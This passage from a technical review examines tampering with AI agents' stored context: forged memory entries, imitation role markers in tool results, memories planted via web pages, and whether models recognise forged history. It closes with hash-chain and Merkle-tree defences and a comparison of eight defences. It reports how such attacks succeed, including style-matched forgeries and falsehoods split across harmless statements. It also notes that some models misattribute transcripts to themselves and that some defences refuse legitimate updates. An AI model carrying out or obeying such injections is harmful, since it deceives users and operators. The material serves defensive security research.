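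These rates assume that someone then sends a request that fits the false entry, because the researchers wrote the requests and entries to match. An intruder who has to wait for the owner to send a matching request would succeed less often. But an intruder who edits the file directly has an advantage over someone who can only talk to the agent, because the agent has no chance to reject the entry before it is stored. When the researchers tried to plant the memories through conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a quarter of them.

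Wang and colleagues tried several defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best was a checklist that the agent goes through before each action. It cut the success rate of memory attacks from 89.2% to 17.5%, but did much less against malicious add-ons, because the computer can run an add-on's code without the model reading it.

Another defence, tested on all four models, was an instruction to the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its own files. False entries got through 5% of the time instead of 87%, but the agents also refused at least 86% of legitimate updates. Because the defence is only an instruction to the model, it can't stop someone from editing the file in another program or restoring an old copy.

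### False role labels inside tool results

An attacker can also get much the same effect as a forged transcript without touching the store. Before a model reads a conversation, software joins the messages into one text, with special markers to show where each role begins. If a web page or document returned by a tool contains imitations of these markers, the model may read part of the tool result as a new message from the user or the developer. Checking the store doesn't detect this or other in-band attacks.

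Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, tested the effect of false role markers on the workplace chat, travel and banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents. Across six open-weight models, ordinary injected instructions succeeded 5.18% of the time on average, and those with false role markers succeeded 32.05% of the time. The increase varied widely by model. The success rate rose from 0.3% to 51.4% on GPT-oss-120b, but only from 6.1% to 19.3% on Grok-2. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

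The same study comes close to testing the same words with and without a role label, an experiment missing from the research on forged replies. Chang and colleagues wrote seven-turn conversations in which an assistant gradually agrees to the attacker's request, and hid them in tool results. Imitation role markers clearly made the attack more effective, at least inside a tool result. It succeeded 45.6% of the time with the markers and 13.8% of the time with plain text that gave the speakers' roles in ordinary words.

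The makers of closed models do not publish their markers, so the researchers attacked these models with markers from open-weight models. The best of these raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 8.2% to 10.3%. Slightly misspelled markers still worked better than plain text, so removing exact markers from tool results is not a complete defence. Warnings in the developer's instructions and reminders of the user's request did not solve the problem either. Detection programs lowered the success rate, but they discarded whole tool results, which left the agent unable to finish many ordinary tasks.

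Even perfect removal would leave another cue, because models also judge who is speaking by the style of the text, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained a simple classifier to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each word. The training passages were identical except for their role labels, so the classifier could learn only the labels' effect. When the researchers then labelled an entire conversation as the user's, the classifier still identified passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average probability of 85%.

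This confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, 2% succeeded where the classifier found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most. In another test, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests. Six OpenAI models complied about 60% of the time, compared with at most 4% for the requests alone. Rewriting the same arguments in a different style lowered the rate to 10%.

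These findings help explain why forged transcripts are so effective. An attacker who edits the store only has to imitate the style of a message, because the harness adds the genuine role label, while one who works through a web page has to imitate the label as well.

### Memories planted through web pages

Some attackers can plant a memory without accessing the agent's memory store or talking to the agent. In *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which a dishonest seller hides instructions in a product page. The user's agent reads the page while shopping, and the harness saves everything the agent saw. During a later task on a different website, the harness retrieves that record as useful background. The agent may then follow the seller's instructions, for example by posting a favorable review.

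The researchers tested this on about 280 pairs of related tasks. When the websites worked normally, the most effective wording succeeded in 22.3% of cases on GPT-5.2, 19.5% on GPT-OSS-120B and 4.6% on GPT-5-mini. The highest rates, 32.5% on GPT-5-mini and 23.4% on GPT-5.2, came when the researchers made clicks fail, reversed the scrolling and garbled the agent's typing.

Zou and colleagues conclude that frustrated agents are easier to manipulate. But the hidden instructions in that test told the agent to act only if it ran into such problems, and the researchers also raised the step limit from 15 to 37. Some of the increase may simply reflect that the condition was now met and the agent had more chances to act.

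All of these rates are well below the 80% to 100% for false entries in OpenClaw's memory file. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but where the text appears probably matters. In OpenClaw, the falsehood was among the agent's own notes, while here it was part of a web page that the agent had read.

### Which edit needs which access

The table compares the attacks by the access they require. The third column assumes that the intruder cannot also change whatever the check relies on, such as a secret key.

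| Attack | Access needed | Would a check of the store detect it? | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| False steps in a web agent's plan or history | Write access to the stored context | Yes | GPT-4o |
| False entries in a cryptocurrency agent's memory | Write access to the database, or a message that the agent will save | Only the direct edit | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| False entries in a personal agent's files | Write access to the owner's computer, or a conversation with the agent | Only the direct edit | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
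| False role labels in a tool result | Control of a page or document that the agent reads | No | GPT-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Memories planted through a web page | Permission to post on a website | No | GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5-122B |

The attacks that a check could detect are also the hardest to carry out, but an attacker could plausibly get the write access they require. Many ElizaOS agents store their memory with outside services. Patlan and colleagues also cite a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and access keys, which researchers found open to the public in January 2025.

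The experiments on plans and cryptocurrency agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their results are not reliable estimates of the rates for current agents. The OpenClaw study is the best evidence that the weakness persists in newer models, though it covers only one agent and 12 kinds of harm.

None of these experiments changed a genuine tool result after the harness had stored it, the way message 3 is changed in the refund example. The study of web agents ruled out changes to what the browser had returned, and Chang and colleagues altered tool results before the agent received them. Editing a stored result might work even better than a false memory, since only the date would change and the message would contain no instruction for the model to reject.

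## Can a model tell that its history has been edited?

Editing stored context would be less dangerous if the model noticed the edit. Even without another copy of its history, it might recognize that a reply doesn't sound like its own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, call this ability prefill awareness. They use the term for detecting forged replies anywhere in the history, as well as forged openings to a reply.

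### A test with harmless preferences

A model that rejects a forged reply about hacking may be reacting to the hacking rather than the forgery. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used 1,527 harmless questions with two possible answers, such as a wildflower garden or a manicured lawn. They asked a model each question in seven wordings and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a stable preference on 652 of the questions.

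The researchers then tampered with the model's side of the conversation in three ways. They wrote the beginning of its reasoning, wrote the first 25 or so words of its answer, or inserted a complete earlier reply and had the user ask for a final choice. The forged text supported either the answer the model preferred or the opposite one.

They measured two outcomes. Detection means the model, when asked afterwards, answers that someone else inserted some of its earlier words. In the main test, the model could not reason before answering. Resistance means the model's final choice departs from the position in the forged text, whether or not the model reports anything wrong. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5 when the forged text opposed its preference.

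| What the researchers forged | Detected | Detected, but followed anyway | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm about its own untouched output. Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a measure called balanced accuracy. If D is the share of forgeries that the model detects and F is the share of genuine texts that it wrongly disowns, then

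balanced accuracy = ½ [D + (1 − F)].

A model that disowns everything has D = 1 and F = 1, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. For forged reasoning, Opus 4.5 had D = 0.352 and F = 0. It missed almost two-thirds of the forgeries, but its balanced accuracy was 67.6% because it never disowned genuine reasoning. For forged earlier replies, which most resemble an edit to a stored transcript, balanced accuracy was only about 55%.

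Detection rates varied widely among the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of forged reasoning, while four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, detected almost none. Some of those four could detect a forgery if its style was strange enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of forgeries rewritten in capital letters, but 96% of those rewritten in a cute internet dialect.

Detection also depends on the wording of the question and on whether the model can reason before answering. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, its balanced accuracy on forged reasoning rose to 96%, and under the most effective prompting it detected 95% of these forgeries. For forged earlier replies, the better prompts raised balanced accuracy only to about 70%. A plainer question, which asked whether the model had written every word but didn't mention prefill attacks, made detection worse for all three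 kinds of forgery.

### Why detection and resistance come apart

Across all the models and conditions, detecting a forgery was almost unrelated to resisting it. The correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Wang and colleagues found that detection and resistance depend on different features of the text. They had other models rephrase the forgeries, changing the style but not the arguments. For Opus 4.5, the rephrasing multiplied the odds of detection by about 4.7 and had almost no effect on resistance. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32, but the odds of detection by only 1.7.

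The factor of 32 is less surprising given how the test counts resistance. When the forged text argues for what the model already prefers, the model has to choose against its own preference to count as resisting. Resistance in this test may therefore be little more than a return to the model's usual answer. Opus 4.5 also resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate hardly changed.

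The replies support this reading. In one example, a forged reply chose an open-plan office over a private nook. Opus 4.5 then chose the nook, but it still took the forged answer to be its own, explaining that its first answer had leaned toward what sounds good socially.

The same pattern was stronger when Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 higher-stakes questions about ethics and about behavior such as seeking power or deceiving people. Opus 4.5 resisted forged reasoning in 86.8% of cases, up from 48.7% in the earlier test, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%. Almost none of its replies identified the forged text as someone else's. Instead, they attributed the problem to the question or apologized for an earlier mistake.

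In the refund example, a model with a firm habit of following shop policy might refuse to honor a forged promise. That would help the shop, but nobody would learn that an intruder had been in the database. The model has no strong habit about which address should receive a payment, so habit would not protect against a forged address.

### Misleading clues

When Opus 4.5 explained why it thought someone had forged its reasoning, it cited an odd format or structure 97% of the time. Usually it meant a visible label around the reasoning, a label it rarely writes when answering casual questions. The researchers could not edit the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they put the forged reasoning in the visible reply, and this test design introduced the label. The label can't fully explain the model's suspicion, since some genuine replies also contained it and the model didn't disown those. Still,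 an intruder's edit might not leave such a clue. When openings or earlier replies were forged, the model mostly cited a style that didn't match its own.

Longer agent transcripts contain more clues, but many of them are misleading. Wang and colleagues had six models fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, then asked each model whether it had written a given transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript if the fix had worked. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly every transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

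Stray formatting also affected the answers. When the testing software reloaded saved conversations, it sometimes added a tag to messages GPT-5.2 had written. The tag did not appear in the software's transcript viewer, but the models received it, and Opus 4.5 cited it as evidence that a message wasn't its own. Removing the tags changed the model's attribution rate by 24 percentage points on chat transcripts, and by 8.5 points in the opposite direction on the software tasks. Any harness that saves and reloads messages could introduce similar marks, so a model might treat a genuine history as suspect.

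Better prompting did not reliably solve these problems. When asked a simple question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% on the software transcripts. When the prompt asked it to think carefully first, its accuracy fell to 52.2%, although reasoning had helped a great deal in the preference test. For Opus 4.6, a detailed explanation of prefill attacks raised balanced accuracy from 54.3% to 86.3%. A developer would need to test prompts on the particular model and task to find the best wording.

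The highest detection rate in an agent setting came from Opus 4.5, which disowned 88% of the synthetic transcripts in which an agent stole data, sabotaged research or did something similar. This rate is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers had no genuine transcripts of Opus 4.5 behaving this way and so could not measure false alarms. A model that disowned all bad behavior would score at least as high. Safety evaluations that use forged histories to test whether a model will continue misbehaving may overestimate its alignment if the model stops only because it recognizes that the history isn't its own.

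### What models say about harmful prefills

Open-weight models give even less reliable answers about their own output. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, tested ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They sent 1,085 harmful requests and used prefills to make the models start complying. In the next turn, they asked either whether the model had meant to give that response or whether anyone had tampered with it.

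Nguyen and colleagues took the question about intent word for word from Lindsey's 2025 study of introspection, which tested whether models could name concepts that the researcher had inserted into their internal activity. Models sometimes could, which suggests some access to their own internal states. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether this kind of ability also helps a model under attack.

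It helped only partly. When the prefill had changed whether the response was safe, the models said they had intended a little over a quarter of the prefilled responses. They also disowned about half of the responses they had written without interference. The best model, Qwen3-14B, claimed about 87% of its own responses and 12.7% of the prefilled ones. The models with 3 or 4 billion parameters showed little or no difference between the two, and some claimed the prefilled responses more often than their own.

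The same models answered differently when asked about tampering. Three of the Qwen models, including Qwen3-14B, almost always denied that anyone had tampered with the response, whether or not someone had. If these models could reliably tell what they had written, the wording of the question shouldn't make so much difference.

Much of this apparent recognition seems to come from safety training. When the models disowned a prefilled response, Llama models mostly cited their policies, while Gemma models mostly cited a failure of their safety protocols. The gap between genuine and prefilled responses shrank almost to zero when Nguyen and colleagues altered the models' weights to remove the internal activity pattern associated with refusing requests. Removing a random pattern also narrowed the gap in several models, so refusal may not be the whole explanation.

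When researchers replaced the harmful prefills with harmless, unrelated text, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B could no longer distinguish prefilled responses from their own, though Gemma models still could. A harmless-looking edit, such as a forged note that a manager approved a refund, contains nothing that conflicts with safety training, so models like Qwen's would be unlikely to identify it as text they hadn't written.

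### Edits to a model's reasoning

The studies discussed so far inserted text, but an intruder can also delete it. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested both insertions and deletions on four open-weight reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5. The models worked through mathematics problems and difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers altered half of the resulting reasoning, returned it to the models, and asked whether anyone had changed it.

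Even when warned that the reasoning might have been altered, the models detected changes only modestly better than chance, and often not by a statistically significant margin. This was true even when the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning or replaced all the reasoning with another model's. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models notice oddities in general and have no special knowledge of how they themselves reason.

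In a further test, the researchers told the models that one step had been changed and asked them to find it. On one set of questions, the models found an irrelevant inserted step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they found a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. This suggests that an agent might not notice a missing refusal or payment record, although nobody in these studies deleted a whole message from a conversation.

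### Could a model's suspicion serve as a defence?

The case for using the model as a guard is that it already reads the whole history before every action. This check needs no keys or extra storage, and in the preference test Opus 4.5 caught some forgeries with no false alarms. A developer could ask the model about its history before any payment and stop if the model reports a problem.

Unless it is asked, though, a model will almost certainly not mention tampering. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from other sources. When they asked 14 models to rate how suspicious that turn was, Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversations, Opus 4.5 and Opus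 4.6 each mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of replies, and the other models never did. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier summary by Africa, Souly and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, also describes the ability as shallow and rarely spontaneous.

This test measures something slightly different from self-recognition, because the models hadn't written the original turns either. They only had to notice that one turn didn't match the others. Some failed even when the mismatch was extreme. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the replacement turn was about a software tool. Claude Sonnet 4 gave it the highest suspicion score when asked, but otherwise continued the conversation as if the turn weren't there.

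A warning in the developer's instructions raised Opus 4.5's detection rate by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45 points. But with the warning, the model also abandoned positions in its own genuine earlier replies in 12% of cases, up from 1%. An agent that doubts its genuine history may repeat work or go back on a real promise to a customer.

When tampering is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied writing 4% of its own earlier replies. Suppose a shop has 100,000 conversations with one such reply in each, and an intruder has edited ten of them. The shop would receive about 4,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. If the agent stopped at every alarm, it would turn away hundreds of honest customers for each edited conversation it caught.

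An intruder can also make forgeries harder to recognize by imitating the model's writing. When Wang and colleagues modeled forged text on samples of Opus 4.5's writing, the model's detection rate fell from about a third to 6% for reasoning, and to zero for openings and earlier replies. Sonnet 4.5's rate for forged reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. An intruder who can edit a transcript can usually read it too, and so already has such samples.

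Training has produced poor results so far. Nguyen and colleagues trained models to claim their own responses and disown prefilled ones. This widened the gap between how often the models claimed genuine and prefilled responses on all the larger models they trained, mostly because the models claimed more of the genuine ones. It didn't improve the answers to the question about tampering, and it raised the success rate of prefill attacks on most models, by up to 28.6 percentage points. The researchers recommend checking outputs with an independent safeguard instead of relying on the model's account of itself.

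These results may not hold for the newest models, because the main experiments require services that accept prefills, and Anthropic's later models reject them. In a system card, a developer's published report on a model's testing, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, though it improves on most other measures of alignment. This measures whether forged text can steer the model, so it is only weak evidence about whether the model would recognize the forgery.

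Even if a model were better at recognizing its own writing, it would still be unable to detect some edits. If an intruder changes the date in message 3 of the refund conversation, the model has no familiar style to compare the text with, because it didn't write that message. If the intruder restores last month's memory file, every word in it is genuine. A fingerprint stored where the intruder can't change it would reveal both edits.

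## How do hash chains reveal an edit?

A hash chain gives each message in a transcript a fingerprint that also depends on every message before it. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the last fingerprint can recompute the chain to check whether any message has changed. This check doesn't use the model, so it detects a forged reply in the model's own style as easily as a clumsy one.

### Linking the five messages

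The chain uses a hash function H, such as the widely used SHA-256, and a fixed starting value h₀, which can be public. If m₁ to m₅ are the five messages of the refund conversation, the harness computes a fingerprint for each message as it saves it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The customer's first request gets h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ m₁), the tool call gets h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ m₂), and so on up to h₅, the chain head. Each mᵢ must include the role label as well as the text, because otherwise an intruder could relabel a customer's message as the agent's without changing any fingerprint.

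Before calling the model again, the harness recomputes the fingerprints from the stored messages and compares them with the saved ones. The table shows the result after two kinds of edit. Its fingerprints are invented and have four characters, while a real SHA-256 fingerprint has 64.

| Message | Saved fingerprint | After someone alters message 3 | After someone deletes message 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
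| 1. Refund request | 3f7a | 3f7a | 3f7a |
| 2. Tool call | b21c | b21c | b21c |
| 3. Tool result | 90de | **5ac4** | 90de |
| 4. Refusal | 47f1 | **e803** | (missing) |
| 5. Second request | c6b8 | **1d92** | **7e35** |

Changing the date in message 3 changes that message's fingerprint. Message 4 still has the same text, but its fingerprint changes too because it depends on message 3's, and this in turn changes message 5's. If message 4 is missing, message 5 comes directly after message 3, so the harness computes H(h₃ ‖ m₅) instead of H(h₄ ‖ m₅) and gets a different head. Inserting or reordering messages changes the head for the same reason.

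To escape detection, an intruder would need a different history with the same head. Suppose two histories both end in h₅. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint, so both histories must have the same m₅ and h₄. The same reasoning applies to h₄, and so on back to the first message, so the two histories are identical. If one history were longer, one of its fingerprints would have to equal the starting value h₀, which is also infeasible to arrange.

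A single hash of the whole transcript would detect the same edits and add little work, since the harness has to read the whole transcript anyway to send it to the model. A chain has two advantages. Adding a message means hashing only that message and the previous fingerprint, and each stage of the conversation has its own fingerprint, which someone can save or sign at the time.

### Recomputing the chain

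Like a single hash, a chain gives no protection if the intruder can overwrite it. After changing message 3, the intruder can compute the new fingerprints 5ac4, e803 and 1d92 and write them over the saved ones. The harness then finds no mismatch when it checks the chain.

Giovanny and colleagues tested this weakness. Their check caught all 126 edits per model when the intruder left the saved fingerprint alone, but none of 20 when the intruder also replaced the fingerprint.

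One remedy is to protect the head with a MAC tag, t = MAC(k, h₅), which an intruder without the key k can't produce for a new head. One tag is enough because the head depends on every message. *SHA-3 Derived Functions* (Kelsey, Chang and Perlner, 2016), written for NIST, specifies a standard MAC called KMAC.

The key has to be stored where the intruder can't read it. In the car rental demonstration, the tester could write to the chat database but had not taken over the chatbot's software. A key held by that software would have exposed the six false messages. An intruder who controls the harness can use the key too, although replacing keys regularly can still protect older entries.

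The other remedy is to keep a copy of the chain head where the intruder can't change it, such as in a separate database or with an outside party. A SHA-256 head is 32 bytes however long the conversation is. In the example, the outside copy is still c6b8, which doesn't match the intruder's new head of 1d92, so the edit is detected. This method needs no secret, and an auditor who doesn't trust the shop can use it.

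However, someone has to make the comparison. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. They add that the log doesn't protect entries that a dishonest operator knows will escape an audit. A harness that checks the transcript before every call avoids this problem for its own use, but a company that keeps chat records for a future dispute may not look at them for years.

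A trustworthy head alone shows that something has changed, but not necessarily what. The first mismatch in the table points to message 3 only because the saved fingerprints are the originals. If the intruder has replaced them, the harness finds no mismatch until it checks the outside copy of the head.

### Missing endings

If an intruder deletes messages 4 and 5 along with their fingerprints, the remaining three still form a valid chain, because h₃ does not depend on later messages. The agent would see a request and an order lookup, with no sign that it had refused.

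A secret key doesn't help detect a missing ending if the harness saves a new tag after every message, because the old tag for h₃ remains valid. The harness needs a trustworthy record of the latest head or the number of messages. A closing entry can mark the end of a conversation only once the conversation is finished.

The chain also can't reveal a message that the harness never saved, such as the manager's approval lost in a crash.

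### Writing the same message the same way

Hash functions work on exact bytes, so even a harmless change in format produces a different fingerprint. Many harnesses store messages as JSON, a text format made of named fields. JSON allows many versions of the same content. The fields can come in any order, the spaces between them have no meaning, and 4.50 is the same number as 4.5. If a database rearranges the fields when it saves a message, the harness may report tampering when there was none.

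*JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a fixed form that avoids most of these false alarms. It sorts fields by name, removes optional spaces and writes each number in one standard way. It keeps lists in their original order, which is essential for the messages in a transcript. The harness can store the message in any form and convert it to the fixed form just before hashing.

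JCS still treats some text that looks identical on screen as different. For example, a computer can store the letter é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. JCS also handles numbers with limited precision, so very long order numbers can be rounded to the same value, and an edit to the last digit might leave the fingerprint unchanged. To avoid this, Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing long numbers as text.

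A harness can also create ambiguity by joining fields without marking where each one ends. Order 12 with a refund of 345 and order 123 with a refund of 45 both become 12345, so they get the same fingerprint even though the hash function works correctly. Kelsey and colleagues specify a function called TupleHash to prevent this. It takes a list of fields and gives different lists different fingerprints, even if their fields join into the same text.

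### Merkle trees

Proving that an entry belongs to a hash chain requires everything from that entry to the head. This is easy for five messages but impractical for a log of millions of agent actions. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter by combining fingerprints in pairs.

Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates a hash tree with four records. The log hashes each record, giving A, B, D and F. It then hashes the first pair to get C = H(A ‖ B) and the second to get G = H(D ‖ F), and hashes C and G together to get the tree head. Changing any record changes every hash on the path from that record to the head.

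To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the record along with F and C. The verifier hashes the record to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G to get the head. If the result matches a trusted copy of the head, the record is genuine. The verifier doesn't need to see the other three records.

The number of fingerprints in such a proof grows with the number of levels in the tree. A tree for a log of 80 million entries has only 27 levels. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving one entry in a log of that size might take 800 MB of data with a hash chain, compared with 3 KB in their tree-based prototype.

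Their main contribution is a short proof that a log has only grown since an earlier check. Suppose an auditor saved the head when an agent's log had three entries, and the log now has seven. The operator sends five fingerprints: one for the first two entries combined, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 combined, and one for entry 7. The auditor computes the old head from the first two fingerprints and the new head from all five. If both results match the heads the auditor holds, the first three entries haven't changed. An operator who had rewritten entry 2 couldn't produce this proof.

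Merkle trees also help when users reword a question or regenerate a reply. In a simple chain, the replaced messages would appear to be missing, so Xing and colleagues start a new branch instead. If the refund customer rewords the second request, both versions share the same chain up to the refusal and then separate.

The last fingerprint of each branch goes into a Merkle tree for the conversation, and the heads of all the conversations go into another tree for the account. The user and the server both sign the head of the account's tree. In a Python prototype, the cryptographic work took at most a few milliseconds, and the security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text.

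### ContextNest: chains for company documents

Agents also read policies and manuals, which change over time. Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026), in *ContextNest*, describe open-source software that keeps a hash chain for each document, with one link per version. Each new fingerprint covers

- the previous fingerprint
- a hash of the new content
- the version number
- the editor's name
- the time of the edit.

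If someone edits last month's refund policy, or only backdates it, the fingerprints of that version and every later one no longer match.

Separate chains can't show which versions of different documents were in use at the same time. ContextNest therefore creates a checkpoint whenever someone publishes a document. The checkpoint lists every published document with its current version and fingerprint, and includes the hash of the previous checkpoint. If an auditor asks why an agent refused a refund, the company can find the checkpoint in force that day and reconstruct the policy the agent read.

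The paper's security claims are inconsistent. Its threat model includes an intruder who can write to the documents and their version histories, and it presents the hash chain as the defence. But according to its discussion of limitations, someone with write access can change both the content and the hashes. The checkpoints don't solve this problem. ContextNest can rebuild a lost checkpoint log from the document histories, so an intruder with write access to everything could presumably rewrite those histories and then rebuild the log to match. As with the refund transcript, the company would need a secret key or a copy of the latest checkpoint hash kept in a safe place.

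Sulpovar and colleagues had not yet tested tamper detection when they wrote their paper. They planned to try six kinds of attack and expected to detect every instance of five of them, which is reasonable if the attacker doesn't change the hashes. They also write that JCS, which ContextNest uses, removes differences such as the one between the two Unicode forms of é, but the JCS specification explicitly preserves them. Two programs that handle accents differently could therefore disagree about whether a document has changed.

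The paper's experiments only test how well systems find the right document. One used 30 questions whose answers had changed between an old version of a document and the current one. An AI judge passed 97% of answers when ContextNest selected the documents. Ordinary keyword search scored 93% when it could also find old versions, and 90% when it couldn't. These gaps amount to one or two questions, and removing the old versions didn't improve the search, so the experiment provides little evidence about the danger of outdated documents.

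### Eight defences under the same tests

Checking the stored history guards only one of the routes a falsehood can take to a model. In November 2026, Giovanny and colleagues published a comparison of eight kinds of defence across 3,249 sessions with models from three families. They reused the 15-turn conversations and false versions of known facts from their earlier study.

They distinguish three places where an attacker can put a falsehood: the stored history of earlier turns, the content supplied with the current message (such as documents and tool results), and the current instruction. The table shows how the defences performed against edits to stored history and against orders to treat a falsehood as true. The last column gives the share of harmless sessions that each defence flagged.

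| Defence | Edits to history detected | False orders detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Signing every change | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hashes with a protected ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Markers around outside data | 10% | 100% | 45% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Warning the model about attacks | 10% | 100% | 35% |
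| Testing with a known answer | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Rules against overriding instructions | Not tested | 100% | 0% to 40% |

The first three defences perform identically because the intruder in this comparison changed only the history. Signatures and ledgers are useful when the intruder also replaces the saved hash or restores an old copy. The comparison included neither attack, so it can't show which of the three defences is best. It also only simulated the ledger's protected hardware.

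In a larger test of the plain hash check, the researchers ran 600 sessions without changing the history, and the check raised no false alarms. When n trials produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, which here is 0.5%. A stronger reason to expect no false alarms is that the same bytes always produce the same hash.

The next four defences, all classic protections against prompt injection, flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions, largely because they react to expressions such as "peer-reviewed" that also occur in ordinary conversation. Each figure comes from only 20 sessions, so the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 70%. All four had identical detection rates, which suggests that the results may depend more on similar word filters in the test software than on differences between the techniques.

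The last row combines three sets of rules. The crudest set rejects any message that resembles an overriding instruction. It flagged 40% of ordinary harmless sessions and all of the harmless sessions worded like such an instruction. The other two check where text came from and remove or reject instructions that arrive as data. They raised no false alarms, and the models affirmed the falsehood in at most 1.2% of replies. But when the researchers reworded the order as a plain statement, the models affirmed the falsehood about as often with these rules (48% to 50%) as without them (49%).

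The researchers wanted the hash check to add less than 5% to the typical response time, but they measured increases of 11.6% on Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and 13.8% on GLM-4.5-Air. The increase on GLM-4.5-Air was more than three seconds per turn. Hashing a conversation takes microseconds, so most of the delay probably came from something else, such as variation in the speed of the model providers' services.

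### What the coverage theorem proves

Giovanny and colleagues also state a theorem about attacks that succeed through a single change in one of the three places. It assumes that the attacker can't alter the saved hashes or the list of approved sources, and that the component that makes the record is honest. Under these conditions, a hash check stops attacks on stored history, a source check stops attacks on supplied content, and neither raises a false alarm.

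Part of this is true by definition, as the paper acknowledges. An attack is classed as an attack on stored history if it would fail if nobody could change that history, and the other two categories are defined the same way. Everything the model reads comes through one of the three places, so every single-change attack fits at least one category.

The researchers' tests don't always fit their definition. They count two kinds of attack as edits to history, and each accounts for half of the 126. In the published script for one kind, the edit puts a true answer into the history, and the falsehood arrives in the user's next question. That attack could work even if nobody could change the history, so by their definition it belongs with attacks on the current instruction. The hash check still flags the edit because it detects changed bytes, whether the new text is true or false.

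The guarantee for stored history follows from the hash function's collision resistance, by the same reasoning as for the refund chain. The 126 detections therefore mainly confirm that the software works as intended. Repeating the test on a second model adds little, because the hash check doesn't use the model.

For supplied content, the theorem appears broader than its proof, which covers only falsehoods that leave a visible fault in the record of the content's source, such as an unknown source or a false role label. The source check caught all 60 examples of each, with no false alarms. But if an attacker changes a page on an approved website, the source record is still correct, so the check accepts the page.

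The researchers make no such promise for the current instruction. They argue that no check outside the model can detect every attack there without also flagging legitimate instructions. Their argument, which they call informal, considers two prompts that differ in wording but affect the model identically, and concludes that a detector can't separate them. This doesn't follow, because a detector can use the difference in wording, and it doesn't need to separate prompts that have the same effect. A more convincing reason is that the same instruction can be legitimate from a developer and an attack from a stranger, so a detector can't classify it by wording alone.

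The theorem also doesn't predict how much a check will change a model's answers. When the hash check restored GLM-4.5-Air's altered history, the model affirmed the falsehood in 2.7% of replies, compared with 2.5% in the earlier study without a defence. There was little harm to prevent, and the user's next question still repeated the falsehood after the history was restored.

A test on poisoned agent memories showed a much larger benefit. The attacks succeeded in 77.1% of 35 cases without a defence and 37.1% with the hash check. Only 21 of the cases changed stored data, so the check had nothing to detect in the other 14. The researchers wrote the cases themselves from a published description of another benchmark, whose test cases were not yet public.

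### Falsehoods split into harmless pieces

An attacker can avoid all these checks by splitting a falsehood across several statements. In the refund example, one genuine document might grant loyal customers extra time, another might list this customer as loyal, and a third might give the length of the extension. The agent could then conclude that the shop owes a refund, even if the shop never meant the three to apply together.

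The hash check finds no change, because the harness saved each statement exactly as it arrived. The source check finds three approved sources, and the instruction filter finds no instructions. Only the conclusion the model draws from combining the statements is false, and none of the checks examines it.

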